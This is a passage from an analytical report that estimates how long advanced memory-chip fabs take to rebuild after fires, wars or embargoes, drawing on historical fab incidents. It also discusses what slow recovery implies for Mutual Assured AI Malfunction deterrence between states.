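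That is much longer than ATI, one of UICC's partners, expected. ATI thought the fab might be closed for up to a year. Sherin, in *Comprehensive risk management for IC fabs*, cites a more pessimistic prediction, from a news report at the time, that the fab would stay shut until at least 1999.

UMC may have had little reason to rebuild quickly. It had arranged replacement capacity of 15,000 wafers a month at other fabs, including one belonging to the Taiwanese memory maker Nan Ya, and planned to finish two more fabs by 1999. The industry had more capacity than it needed when *UMC restructures and forms joint ventures* (Furst, 1999) described the company as recovered from the fire. UMC also seems to have used the rebuild to modernise. The fab began with a 0.35-micron process, but by 2003 its processes ranged from 0.25 to 0.09 microns.

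During a shortage, a company might have rebuilt UICC sooner, though 27 months is similar to the 21 to 35 months that recent Korean memory fabs need from the start of construction to first output. Refitting a sound building can be quicker. Renesas took about a year to refit and reopen a fab in Yamanashi, Japan, that it had closed in 2014, according to Data Center Dynamics. The fab needed a new cleanroom and new equipment, but it makes power semiconductors, which are much simpler than advanced memory.

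### Strikes on a Russian chip plant

Deliberate attacks on chip plants are rare. The best-known target is Kremniy El in Bryansk, Russia, near the Ukrainian border. It makes fairly simple chips and other electronic parts, many for the Russian military. The plant suspended work after a Ukrainian attack in October 2024. Reuters, citing Russian state media, reported that it suspended work again after another attack in January 2025.

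The second suspension implies that at least part of the plant had restarted within about three months. It doesn't show how much output had returned, and a company supplying an army in wartime has good reason to hide damage and delays. Production can also stop because power is lost or a building has to be made safe, even if most of the machines survive.

Kremniy El is therefore weak evidence of how fast a plant can replace destroyed equipment. Its older processes also tolerate more dust and vibration than advanced DRAM production does, and used machines for them are easier to find. The case does show that an attacker can strike again while the owner is still repairing earlier damage, as also happened at Amazon's data centres in Bahrain.

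### Two small fires at M15X

In June 2026 SK Hynix had two fires in less than two weeks at its Cheongju campus. On 1 June a fire broke out in a gas room that connects the new M15X fab to the older M15. Some fluorine gas escaped and about 3,600 people had to leave, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fire at SK hynix Cheongju Plant... 3,600 Evacuated Due to Fluorine Leak*. A company official said production would not be disrupted, Tom's Hardware reported.

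The second fire, on 12 June, started in a gas room inside M15X. Sprinklers put it out within about 10 minutes, but eight workers went to hospital and about 4,000 people had to leave, according to Herald Business. Borecraft's *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix’s HBM fab* (2026), a blog post drafted with AI, says SK Hynix again reported no effect on output.

These incidents injured people but were near misses for memory supply. The Wuxi fire also burnt only a small area, but smoke reached the cleanrooms and the plant lost months of production. Similar contamination at M15X could reduce the supply of memory for AI accelerators, because M15X makes the type of DRAM that SK Hynix uses in its HBM4.

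### Applying these cases to advanced memory

Most of these companies still had a usable building, their engineers and their records, and toolmakers were willing to help. Even so, the Wuxi and Naka fabs took three to seven months to recover. A company that had lost a whole fab would have to do the same cleaning, installation and testing, and also need a new building and a full set of machines. Three to seven months is therefore a safe lower limit for a total loss, but far too low as an estimate.

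A leading DRAM fab damaged in 2026 as Wuxi was in 2013 would probably recover more slowly. Wuxi had no EUV scanners, and its suppliers could deliver new machines within three months. An EUV scanner ordered now would take about two years to arrive. SK Hynix could again borrow machines from its other fabs, but those fabs would then make less memory at a time when it is scarce. Customers might also want to test HBM from the repaired line before accepting it.

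Outside help would be harder to find after a wider disaster, because several damaged fabs would compete for the same engineers, cleaning crews and spare parts. Naka's 1,600 workers a day were repairing just one building. Renesas did get even more help after the 2011 earthquake, while much of Japan was dealing with the disaster, but Naka was a bottleneck for the car industry, and carmakers had large workforces to send. South Korea's memory fabs might get similar support from Samsung's other businesses and from AI companies, though few of those workers would know how to repair a DRAM tool.

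Much less evidence exists on total losses. UICC and AKM both lost fabs that were small by today's standards and did not make leading memory. Both companies also had alternatives that made rebuilding less urgent, which partly explains their long delays. Neither case shows how fast a rich memory maker could rebuild during a shortage, or how long it would take if it had also lost its engineers.

The famous accidents are also a poor guide to how often fabs are seriously damaged. Sherin describes an insurance database with 407 reported incidents at chip factories between 1977 and 1997, and gives an estimate that the true number was above 2,500. Reported losses averaged about $1.3 million in the first half of the 1990s. Almost all of those incidents were far smaller than the fires at Wuxi or UICC.

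Early estimates of damage and recovery time can be much too low. Samsung's Austin fab took several times as long to recover as the one-week minimum in TrendForce's forecast, and UICC took more than twice as long as ATI's upper estimate. A 1996 fire at a new fab owned by Winbond, another Taiwanese chipmaker, was first estimated to have caused $80 million to $100 million in damage, but insurers eventually paid $222 million and Winbond sued for $206 million more. Other forecasts were accurate or too pessimistic. TrendForce's estimate of three to six months for Wuxi proved right, and Renesas beat its first schedule in 2011. Forecasts are probably least reliable before specialists have inspected the tools, and at Nobeoka crews had not cleared the wreckage after five months.

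## Adding up the schedule and testing the ten-year figure

A company that lost one advanced memory fab but kept its engineers and other sites would probably need about four years to return to its former output. Replacing most of South Korea's memory capacity would take roughly six years, and perhaps ten if toolmakers failed to expand. A Chinese company under a full equipment embargo might also need about ten years, but that depends on when China can make its own lithography scanners in quantity.

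### Combining the stages

Many stages of a rebuild overlap, so adding up their durations greatly overstates the total time. The finish date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of stages that must happen one after another. A one-year wait for tools adds no delay if the cleanroom takes two years to build, and engineers can start raising the yield on the first tools while others install the rest.

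The table gives durations in months. "Sourced" means that the figure comes from a real project or a published plan.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Clearing the site, design and permits | 2 | 4 | 12 | Assumed |
| Construction to first cleanroom | 16 | 20 | 24 | Sourced: recent Korean fabs and Boise |
| First tools arrive, from the order | 6 | 12 | 24 | Low assumed; others sourced from press reports |
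| Setting up the first tools | 3 | 6 | 15 | Low sourced: M15X; others estimated from plans for Y1, P5 and Boise |
| First wafer goes through the line | 3 | 4 | 4 | Sourced |
| Customer approval, from first wafer | 3 | 6 | 19 | High sourced: Samsung's HBM3E; others assumed |
| Filling the fab with tools, from first cleanroom | 12 | 20 | 28 | Low assumed; others sourced: M15X and Y2 |
| Last EUV scanner arrives, from the order | 17 | 35 | 66 | Calculated, with assumed shares of ASML's output |
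| Normal yield, from first wafer | 7 | 24 | 48 | Calculated, with assumed rates of improvement |

The 28 months for filling a fab come from SK Hynix's plan for Y2 at Yongin. The first cleanroom is due in June 2029, and the company will continue investing until October 2031, according to Evertiq (2026). Even that schedule is for a well-prepared site, since Edaily reports that the power and water systems Y2 needs for its first phase are already 99 percent complete.

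*Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 38 months for an American fab. For a rebuild in the United States, that figure should replace the first two rows.

Three rules turn the durations into dates:

- First wafer: take the later of the dates when the cleanroom opens and the first tools arrive, then add the time to set up the tools and process a wafer.
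- Qualified product: add the time for customer approval.
- Former output: work out when the full fab delivers its chips, when the last scanner has been set up and its first wafers are finished, and when yield is back to normal. The latest of these is the answer.

With the middle values, the cleanroom opens at month 24, the first wafer is finished at month 34, and customers approve the product at month 40. The last scanner contributes from about month 43, and the full fab delivers its chips at month 48. Yield returns to normal only at month 58, so the rebuild takes just under five years.

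The same values would give 99 months, or more than eight years, if the owner instead finished the cleanroom before ordering any tools, waited for the last scanner before setting any up, and began improving yield only after customers had approved the product. Some long estimates may come from adding the stages in this way.

In this calculation, a one-month delay in construction delays the first wafer by a month, but the first tools could arrive a year late without delaying it.

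### Three losses compared

The next table applies these rules to three losses, counting from 1 January 2027. After a war, the count should start when crews can work safely. Each cell also lists the stage that most affects the date.

| Loss | First wafer | Qualified product | Former output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fab, other sites survive | Month 34, November 2029 (construction) | Month 37, February 2030 (customer approval) | Month 48, January 2031 (filling the fab) |
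| Most of South Korea's memory capacity | Month 46, November 2030 (clearing and construction) | Month 52, May 2031 (customer approval) | Month 74, March 2033 (tool supply) |
| Chinese fab under full embargo | Month 43, August 2030 (construction and set-up without suppliers) | Month 49, February 2031 (customer approval) | Months 103–127, 2035–2037 (Chinese scanners) |

The dates are less precise than they look. Even the date for a single fab could easily be off by six months either way, and the last date for China is little more than a guess.

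### One fab

The owner in this case rebuilds in South Korea, redirects tools it has already ordered and copies a similar fab that still works. The tools are ready when the cleanroom opens at month 24. Customers already know the product, so three months for approval seems reasonable. Because the owner has a working fab to copy, yield is back to normal by month 41. However, the owner keeps adding tools until month 44, and chips from the last tools take another four months.

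UICC is an independent check, because its dates weren't used in the table of stages. The estimate of 37 months for a qualified product falls within the 27 to 39 months that UICC needed to begin commercial production. The Korea Times (2026) reports that Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK Hynix's parent company, SK Group, said adding wafer capacity takes at least four to five years. That is close to the estimate of four years for full output.

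If every stage took the shortest time in its range, the fab would return to its former output in 33 months. A company with an empty shell on another site could produce its first wafer about a year sooner, judging by Micron's plans for the fab it is buying at Tongluo.

In the slowest case, clearing, construction and set-up would each take as long as their high estimates, and raising yield would take 24 months because the company had no matching fab to copy. The total would be 79 months, or just over six and a half years. Ten years is therefore too long for one fab, even with a good deal of bad luck.

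### Most of South Korea

South Korea makes about a million DRAM wafers a month. The Korea Herald's *Why Korean memory giants aren't rushing to expand DRAM supply* puts Samsung's output at around 660,000. SK Hynix makes about 550,000, including about 200,000 at Wuxi in China, according to TweakTown's *SK Hynix plans to double wafer production capacity by 2030* (2026). Azernews' *Hypothetical war between South Korea and North Korea cost world $4 trillion* cites a Bloomberg estimate that the Seoul area accounts for 81 percent of the country's chip production, so a single war could affect most of that production.

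Suppose the country loses the capacity to make 800,000 wafers a month but keeps most of its engineers. Clearing several sites and restoring their power and water might take a year. Builders would also be short of crews, so the first cleanroom could take another 24 months.

After that, tools would probably be the main constraint. AMRO (2026), which monitors East Asian economies, puts the cost of a modern fab at $15 billion to $25 billion. If each fab makes 100,000 wafers a month, replacing capacity for 800,000 a month would cost about $160 billion at the midpoint. Tools make up roughly 70 percent of a fab's cost, so they would cost about $112 billion.

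Judging by Y1, the assumed fab size is reasonable. SK Hynix is spending about 31 trillion won ($21 billion) on Y1's construction, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*, and plans to process 300,000 wafers a month there. If the building is 20 to 40 percent of the total cost, as VerWey found for new fabs, Y1 will cost $17 billion to $35 billion per 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity.

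The trade association SEMI (2026) expects DRAM makers worldwide to spend $37 billion on equipment in 2026, and memory makers as a group to spend 11 percent more in 2027. Suppose DRAM spending averages $50 billion a year during the rebuild, South Korea receives half of the equipment, and deliveries start after a year. The formula for the tool queue then gives the time until the last tool arrives:

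**T = 1 + 112/(0.5 × 50) = 5.5 years**

Setting up the last tools and processing wafers on them adds about eight months, bringing the total to 74 months. If South Korea received its usual share of ASML's output, the last EUV scanner would arrive after 3.7 years, so other tools could delay a national recovery for longer than the scanners would.

The rebuilding time depends heavily on the cost and supply of tools. If the tools cost $160 billion and sales of DRAM tools stayed at $37 billion a year, rebuilding would take 124 months, a little over ten years. If tools were cheap and other buyers let the rebuilders have them first, the schedule would depend instead on how long it took to raise yield. With middle values for clearing and construction, output could then return to its former level after 58 months.

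SK Hynix's expansion plans suggest that six years may be optimistic. The company wants to reach about a million wafers a month by 2030 or 2031, which means raising its monthly output by roughly 90,000 wafers each year. If Samsung matched that pace, the two companies would take about four and a half years after the first rebuilt fab was running to add 800,000 wafers a month, and the whole rebuild would take more than eight years. An emergency programme would probably go faster than an ordinary expansion, because the government could give it priority for land, power and labour.

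On the other hand, counting wafers may overstate the task. If the lost fabs mostly made 1a DRAM and the new ones made 1c, South Korea would need only 59 percent as many wafers to produce the same number of bits. The tool bill would fall to about $66 billion if a 1c wafer needed no more equipment than a 1a wafer, though in practice it would need somewhat more. Yield would then determine the finish date, at around month 70.

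Shortages of materials would probably delay the first wafer less. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) give the example of C4F6, a gas used to etch NAND. South Korea makes 23 percent of the world's supply, and permanently losing a producer that size could limit NAND output for two to three years while other companies built new plants. If they started promptly, the gas plants would be ready by about the time the first cleanroom was rebuilt.

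### A Chinese fab under embargo

Suppose CXMT loses one of its advanced fabs and can't buy any foreign tools, parts or servicing. Most of the durations in this case are assumptions, since no company has rebuilt an advanced memory fab under these conditions.

Chinese builders are fast enough to meet the middle values for clearing and construction. Setting up the tools without foreign engineers might take 15 months, the high value. CXMT could then finish its first wafer at month 43 and have a product that Chinese customers accept at month 49.

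To do so, the company would have to take immersion scanners from its surviving fabs, so its total output would hardly rise.

Even these dates may be optimistic, since Fujian Jinhua faced a long delay after its American suppliers left. Unlike Jinhua, though, CXMT would still have its own process engineers and working fabs.

As long as CXMT can't get new scanners, the formula gives no date for a return to its former output. If a Chinese toolmaker could supply dozens of reliable immersion scanners five years after the loss, set-up and the first wafers would take until month 79. Raising the yield on unfamiliar machines could take another two to four years, for a total of about eight and a half to ten and a half years. The five-year assumption matters most, but the evidence for it is weak because SMEE's immersion scanner had no confirmed production user as of April 2026.

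### The argument for ten years

People who expect recovery to take a decade usually rely on some combination of four premises.

| Premise | One fab | Most of South Korea | Chinese fab under embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can't buy the tools | No | Partly: it can, but must wait years | Yes for lithography, less so for other tools |
| The know-how is gone | No | Only if many engineers are lost | Partly: foreign suppliers' engineers leave |
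| Rivals move on a generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The lost capacity is too large to replace quickly | No | Yes | No |

The premise about tools is most plausible under the embargo. A Korean owner could still buy tools, though the queue for them is already growing. TrendForce cites Korean reports that the Korean government wants to double domestic DRAM capacity within five years, and Taiwanese reports that this could increase competition with TSMC and Intel for equipment.

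The know-how is very unlikely to disappear with one building. A war around Seoul is a greater threat to it, because about half of South Korea's population lives in the region, including many of the people who run the country's fabs. BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that a fab needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff, most of them skilled technicians, so eight fabs would need 24,000 to 48,000. If the records survived but few of the engineers did, yield could take four years to recover. Output would then return to its former level at month 94, nearly eight years after work began.

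Rivals would develop newer memory during the rebuild, but this would reduce the value of the recovered output more than it would delay it. HBM3E and HBM4 entered mass production about two years apart. At that pace, a company that took four years to restore its old product would be two generations behind. It would probably build for a newer generation instead, and reaching good yields and getting customer approval could then take longer than estimated above.

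The size of the loss matters only if the destruction covers much of a country. Scale is the best reason to expect a long recovery in South Korea, because toolmakers that can supply one fab fairly quickly may need years to supply eight.

These premises are easy to double count. Waiting for tools, training engineers and replacing a large amount of capacity would happen over the same years, so each premise can be true without adding several years to the total. Ten years is most plausible when one constraint is severe enough to cause that delay by itself, such as a lack of scanners in China or slow growth in tool supply after a Korean disaster.

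### Published estimates

No published engineering study seems to support a ten-year recovery for advanced memory. Most of the figures cited are for Taiwan's logic fabs or for new factories built in peacetime.

In the best-known estimate, BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association say that replacing Taiwan's foundries, which make chips for other companies, could take "a minimum of three years and $350 billion" if the world lost them permanently. The passage doesn't explain how they calculated this. The same report says a fab typically takes two to four years to build and bring into commercial production, and it calls the replacement effort unprecedented, so three years is better read as a lower limit. The estimate also dates from 2021 and doesn't cover memory-chip factories.

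*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) expects that an invasion of Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips "for many years", but doesn't give an exact number. Its reasons are that other fabs would have no free capacity, designers would have to adapt their chips to a different process, and new lines would need time to reach good yields. These reasons would also apply to memory, although memory makers sell more standardised products.

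A much longer figure, about 15 years, comes from an online forum discussion of the destruction of Taiwan's chip industry. The argument there is that the world would have to replace fabs, tools and engineering knowledge together, at a cost of trillions of dollars. That cost is several times the BCG estimate, and the argument includes no schedule showing how the years add up. The 15-year figure also depends on losing most of Taiwan's engineers, although TSMC has staff and fabs in other countries.

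Commentary in Tom's Hardware suggests that electronics could go back 15 to 20 years if both Taiwan and South Korea were devastated. That range describes how old the available technology would be, not how long rebuilding would take. A fab could make 15-year-old types of chip within three years of the start of construction.

*SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity* (Saleem, 2026) has the closest published match to the ten-year figure for memory. It gives about five years for the foundations of new fabs in south-western South Korea, three to four more for cleanrooms and tools, and over ten for the whole manufacturing ecosystem. The article relies on press reports that cite Bank of America and an unnamed Taiwanese industry insider. SK Hynix completed the frame of Y1's first section about 21 months after groundwork began, so the five years for foundations presumably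 include getting land, power, water and permits. A company rebuilding on an established site would already have many of these.

Estimates of how long a single new fab takes vary with what they include. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix to double wafer production within five years, chief says* (2026) quotes Chey as saying at a trade show in June 2026 that a new memory fab takes at least three years. Tom's Hardware (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he said at the same show that a fab on a new site takes more than five. Both figures are plausible if the longer one includes finding and preparing the land.

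Economic models can be too optimistic for estimating rebuilding times. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, assumes that companies can substantially expand fab capacity in just under two years without extreme costs. This assumption is for an industry whose existing factories still work, and the period is shorter than the 34 months estimated above for one rebuilt fab to produce its first wafer.

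*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 war game about Taiwan with officials and business people. Most players didn't know how long alternative chip supplies would take to build or what they would cost. The report recommends better government analysis of the supply chain.

### Money, substitutes and lower demand

Unlimited emergency money would let a government rebuild many fabs at once, but it would do less to speed up each one. In June 2026 SK Hynix brought forward the completion of its four-fab Yongin cluster by 12 years, from 2045 to 2033. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports the company's warning that even this would not meet the expected demand for AI memory. SK Hynix brought forward the first cleanroom at Y1, which was already under construction, by only three months.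 *Chairman Chey Tae-won of SK* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that SK chairman Chey Tae-won promised to buy whatever the expansion needed regardless of cost, but in the same remarks still allowed at least three years for a new fab.

Samsung has moved the opening of its first Yongin fab forward by one to two years, to 2029, according to Financial News' *Samsung says first fab at Yongin semiconductor plant to begin operations* (2026). Companies can therefore save years on early-stage projects, probably in large part by starting sooner. After a disaster, money would also help companies get tools that other buyers had ordered.

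The option of converting surviving lines is a stronger reason to doubt long estimates. The Korea Herald reports that moving a line to a newer chip design takes months and can reduce output at first. This is still much faster than building a fab. Martin and colleagues point out that buyers of ordinary memory can also switch suppliers more easily than buyers of specialised logic chips.

HBM is the most important case for AI. Linda Sui, an analyst quoted by The Korea Herald, estimates that SK Hynix used over 20 percent of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2025 and that Samsung used a similar share. Twenty percent of the two companies' current output would be about 240,000 wafers a month. If a disaster stopped all of this production, Micron could replace it only by moving more than 60 percent of its total DRAM capacity to HBM, on top of what it already uses for HBM. That would leave little for phones,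 laptops and ordinary servers.

Micron would also need many more machines to stack the chips, and their makers already have backlogs of two to three years. Much of the lost HBM supply might therefore return after about three years, more than a year before South Korea's rebuilt fabs had a qualified product. Some new capacity outside the country would help. PC Gamer's *The three big players in computer memory are all building new factories* lists Micron plants in Singapore and Taiwan that should start production in 2027.

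Older chips would help AI less than they would help makers of phones, cars and ordinary servers, because companies design each accelerator for a particular kind of HBM. Accelerator makers could return to older models that use HBM3E, but most HBM3E also comes from South Korea.

A war would also reduce demand, though probably not by enough to prevent a severe shortage. *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand* (Chee, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that supply will cover only about 60 percent of demand by the end of 2027. Losing 800,000 wafers a month would remove about 40 percent of the four leading makers' DRAM capacity. Supply would then cover 36 percent of demand, so demand would have to fall by 64 percent to match it. Wang and colleagues estimate that the shortage before any war losses is only a high single-digit percentage, but demand would still have to fall by about 45 percent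 after the same loss of capacity.

Forecasts of the economic damage are far below that. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a full-scale Korean war would cost the world 3.9 percent of GDP in its first year, according to New Geopolitics' *New Korean War*. It estimates that a war over Taiwan involving the United States would cost 9.6 percent of GDP worldwide and 23 percent in South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*.

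Part of that damage would come from the chip shortage itself, because factories would be unable to make goods that people still wanted. Bloomberg's model cuts the output of industries that use chips in line with the number of chips available, according to a note on its method carried by The Columbian. A deep recession could also slow the rebuilding, because South Korea would have less money and memory makers would have less reason to hurry.

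### Losing data centres and memory fabs together

A war might destroy data halls as well as the fabs that supply their memory. An owner could rebuild a data hall in 12 to 16 months if its grid connection survived, but would still need accelerators with HBM to fill it. If most South Korean capacity were lost, the rebuilt fabs would have no qualified HBM until month 52. The finished data hall could therefore stand empty for three years or more, so paying for faster construction would gain its owner very little.

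Some halls would fill sooner. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 80 percent of the world's HBM, according to the Carnegie Endowment, so roughly a fifth of the current supply would remain, mainly from Micron. A rich company or government could fill its own hall by outbidding other buyers, but that would leave less HBM for them.

If the war also destroyed as many accelerators as the world makes in a year, manufacturers with a fifth of the usual HBM would need about five years to replace the lost computing capacity, even if every accelerator they made went towards replacing it. Micron's conversion of ordinary DRAM lines could shorten this considerably.

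If the war destroyed only one memory fab, HBM would become scarcer and more expensive, but the owner of a destroyed data hall could probably still buy enough to fill a new one. The time needed to complete the building or its power supply would then determine when the new hall could open.

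## What slow recovery means for threats against AI capacity

Some AI policy researchers expect governments to threaten each other's data centres and chip factories to stop a rival from building AI powerful enough to dominate them. The value of such a threat depends partly on how long the damage would last. A country that lost only its data centres could probably replace most of the computing power within a year or two. If it also lost the factories that supply its chips, the delay could be several years, but this would be unlikely to stop a determined government permanently.

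### Installed computers and future ones

Destroying a country's data centres reduces the number of accelerators it has now, while destroying fabs leaves those accelerators running but cuts the supply of new ones. If that supply is growing quickly, most of the accelerators the country will own in a few years haven't been made yet, so it has more to lose from a halt in production.

Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power. It expects to add 100 in the next year, 200 the year after, then 400, and so on. The table compares a one-time loss of 90 percent of the stock with a three-year halt in production, after which additions restart at 100 a year and double as before.

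| End of year | No loss | 90% of stock lost | Three-year halt | Both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 400 | 310 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 800 | 710 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,510 | 200 | 110 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3,110 | 400 | 310 |

After losing 90 percent of its stock, the country is back to 100 units in about eleven months. It remains 90 units short of where it would have been, but this gap matters less each year, and the country reaches 800 units only about six weeks late. The production halt does no harm on the first day but leaves the country three years behind from then on.

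The result depends on fast growth. If the country added a steady 20 units a year, it would need four and a half years to make up the 90 it had lost. The example also assumes that new accelerators have data halls ready to house them. Rebuilding a data hall takes 12 to 16 months if its grid connection survives and much longer if it doesn't, so the first year's deliveries might sit in storage. Private investors and insurers might also be reluctant to back new sites that an enemy could destroy.

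### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for threatening AI infrastructure comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. In early 2025 they proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and responds to criticisms of it.

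The argument for threatening AI capacity starts from the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The only state to have it might develop weapons that could overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it would never use them, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to race to build superintelligence.

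The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but states would threaten to disrupt a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Schmidt's group suggests using the threat mainly against AI systems that carry out AI research with no human involvement, because progress could then become very fast. States would begin with limited measures and escalate only if the rival carried on. The aim is to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on limits and check that others are keeping to them.

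The argument relies on AI infrastructure being hard to protect and slow to replace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of advanced AI chips for months to years because their production is easy to disrupt. For memory chips, construction records support the longer end of that range. A company that lost one advanced fab would need about three years to have a qualified product again, and South Korea would need more than four if it lost most of its memory capacity. Data halls support the argument less well because an owner can often rebuild one in little more than a year.

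Memory fabs are also much less precise targets for a threat than data centres. A data centre may belong to the project that worries a rival, but a memory fab supplies companies all over the world. Most HBM comes from South Korea, so a threat against the fabs that make it would involve a country that might have no part in the dispute.

### Relocation, escalation and credibility

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM would work as its supporters hope. They point out that a developer could rebuild destroyed data centres or move its training to other sites. Methods that spread training across many locations would make moving easier, but it would still require spare computers, and a large AI project would need far more of them than Amazon's Gulf customers did.

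Escalation is a more serious problem for anyone making the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile attack on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

They might also not see superintelligence as such a grave threat. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks, is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the main goal of China's AI community. It also finds that building AGI wouldn't automatically make the United States or China dominant. The paper still recommends that Washington run an exercise to test when and how the United States might try to stop China from developing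 AGI.

A government willing to attack would still have to decide when. AI improves gradually, so a rival could keep taking small steps that each seemed too minor to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked.

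The objection most relevant to recovery times comes from *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its plan will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would bring too much harm. Sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it, and a delay may not deter a government that believes success would bring lasting security or control of the world. The threat would then have to include broader attacks, which would carry a higher risk of war.

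The essay gives a first-hand account of something similar in tabletop exercises. Players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but didn't stop either. The players' choices are some evidence of how people expect governments to behave, but very little evidence of how fast real data centres or fabs would recover.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the country making the threat, and breaks the question into three parts:

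- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- If both of those happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. They are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39 percent.

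Losing the world's main HBM plants would easily delay AI by six months, but it would fall well short of causing the near-certain failure that MIRI thinks denial requires. Slow recovery is therefore more useful to a government that only wants time to negotiate than to one that wants to stop its rival altogether.

### How many years an attack might buy

A 2026 simulation of attacks on American and Chinese computing roughly estimates the delay. It measures progress in effective computing power, which rises with better software as well as more hardware. A new method that halves the computation needed to train a model counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

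The simulation combines a forecast of hardware growth with Epoch AI's data on existing computer clusters. It also uses the forecasting group AI Futures Project's model of how extra hardware speeds up software research. China has about 14 percent of the world's AI computing power by one estimate, and the simulation assumes this share falls to 9 percent by the time of an attack. The simulation then compares when each country would reach a given level of AI, with and without the losses from the attack.

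Losing the largest data centres causes little delay, even if they hold 90 percent of a country's computing power, because the country soon adds more than it lost. Losing leading logic-chip and packaging plants causes a delay that is nearly ten times as long at its peak. That delay shrinks later in development, when the country has installed most of the computers it needs. Losing both data centres and chip plants adds little to the peak delay, but the effect lasts further into development. The delay is much longer if the attacker also keeps destroying 90 percent of new computers as they come into use.

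The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every case, because AI systems are by then doing much of the research and software keeps improving quickly on whatever computers survive.

Governments could also pool the surviving computers. In the simulation, the leading AI company receives 90 percent of them and uses them all for research, whereas it previously spent 37 percent of its computing power on serving customers. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its leading company has 20, of which 12.6 go to research. If an attack destroys 90 of the country's units, the company could get nine of the remaining ten. Its computing power for research would then fall by less than 30 percent, even though the country lost 90 percent of its total.

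Pooling nearly cancels the delay if the country loses both data centres and chip plants. If it loses only chip plants, the leading company could end up with more computing power than if there had been no attack. Pooling would probably work less well in practice, because computers of different types in distant places are hard to use together. It would also take computing power from businesses and public services that rely on it.

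The simulation assumes that the defender is determined to keep racing and that someone will pay for the replacements. A government shaken by an attack might instead agree to slow down, which could cause a much longer delay than the rebuilding. But the attack might also convince the government that it needs superintelligence to protect itself. The simulation's author thinks that physical attacks are too risky and cause too little delay to keep AI development in a lasting stalemate. An attack would be hardest to justify early on, when it would have the most effect but governments would have the least evidence of danger.

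### If the memory plants were lost too

The simulation's supply-chain case leaves HBM makers and ASML undamaged. Adding memory plants to the losses would change the result only if they took longer to recover than the logic fabs, because an accelerator needs both a processor and HBM.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimate that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years. If South Korea also lost most of its memory capacity, its rebuilt fabs would not produce qualified chips for more than four years. The memory loss could therefore extend the shortage of accelerators by a year or more, but it would add little if the foundries took five years to replace.

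Now suppose South Korea loses its memory plants but Taiwan's foundries survive. About a fifth of the world's HBM supply would remain, mainly from Micron. In the example above, the country would add 20 units in the first year instead of 100. If additions stayed at 20 a year, it would have 180 units after four years instead of 1,600, which would put it about three years behind. If additions doubled each year from 20, it would have 400 units and be two years behind. Micron could probably move a lot of ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM after about three years, so the real delay might be closer to two years than three.

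Some countries would lose more than others. The United States might get most of Micron's output, while other countries bid for the rest. China has been unable to buy HBM legally since the American export controls of December 2024, so it would lose less than countries that can. It would still lose smuggled chips and the chance of buying more later. China's main memory maker, CXMT, still has low yields.

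A longer memory outage would probably have less effect on the three-year limit for a late attack, because that limit already covers a case in which the attacker destroys most new computers as they arrive. This is much the same as having almost no new memory. If the simulation is right about software, even a ten-year outage might add little.

The most uncertain part of the calculation is how much software progress depends on experiments. AI researchers need computers to test new ideas as well as to train large models. A country short of memory would fall further behind if progress depends more heavily on experiments than the simulation assumes, but the shortage might hardly slow its progress if AI systems can find better methods with few experiments.

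### Whether attackers overestimate the damage

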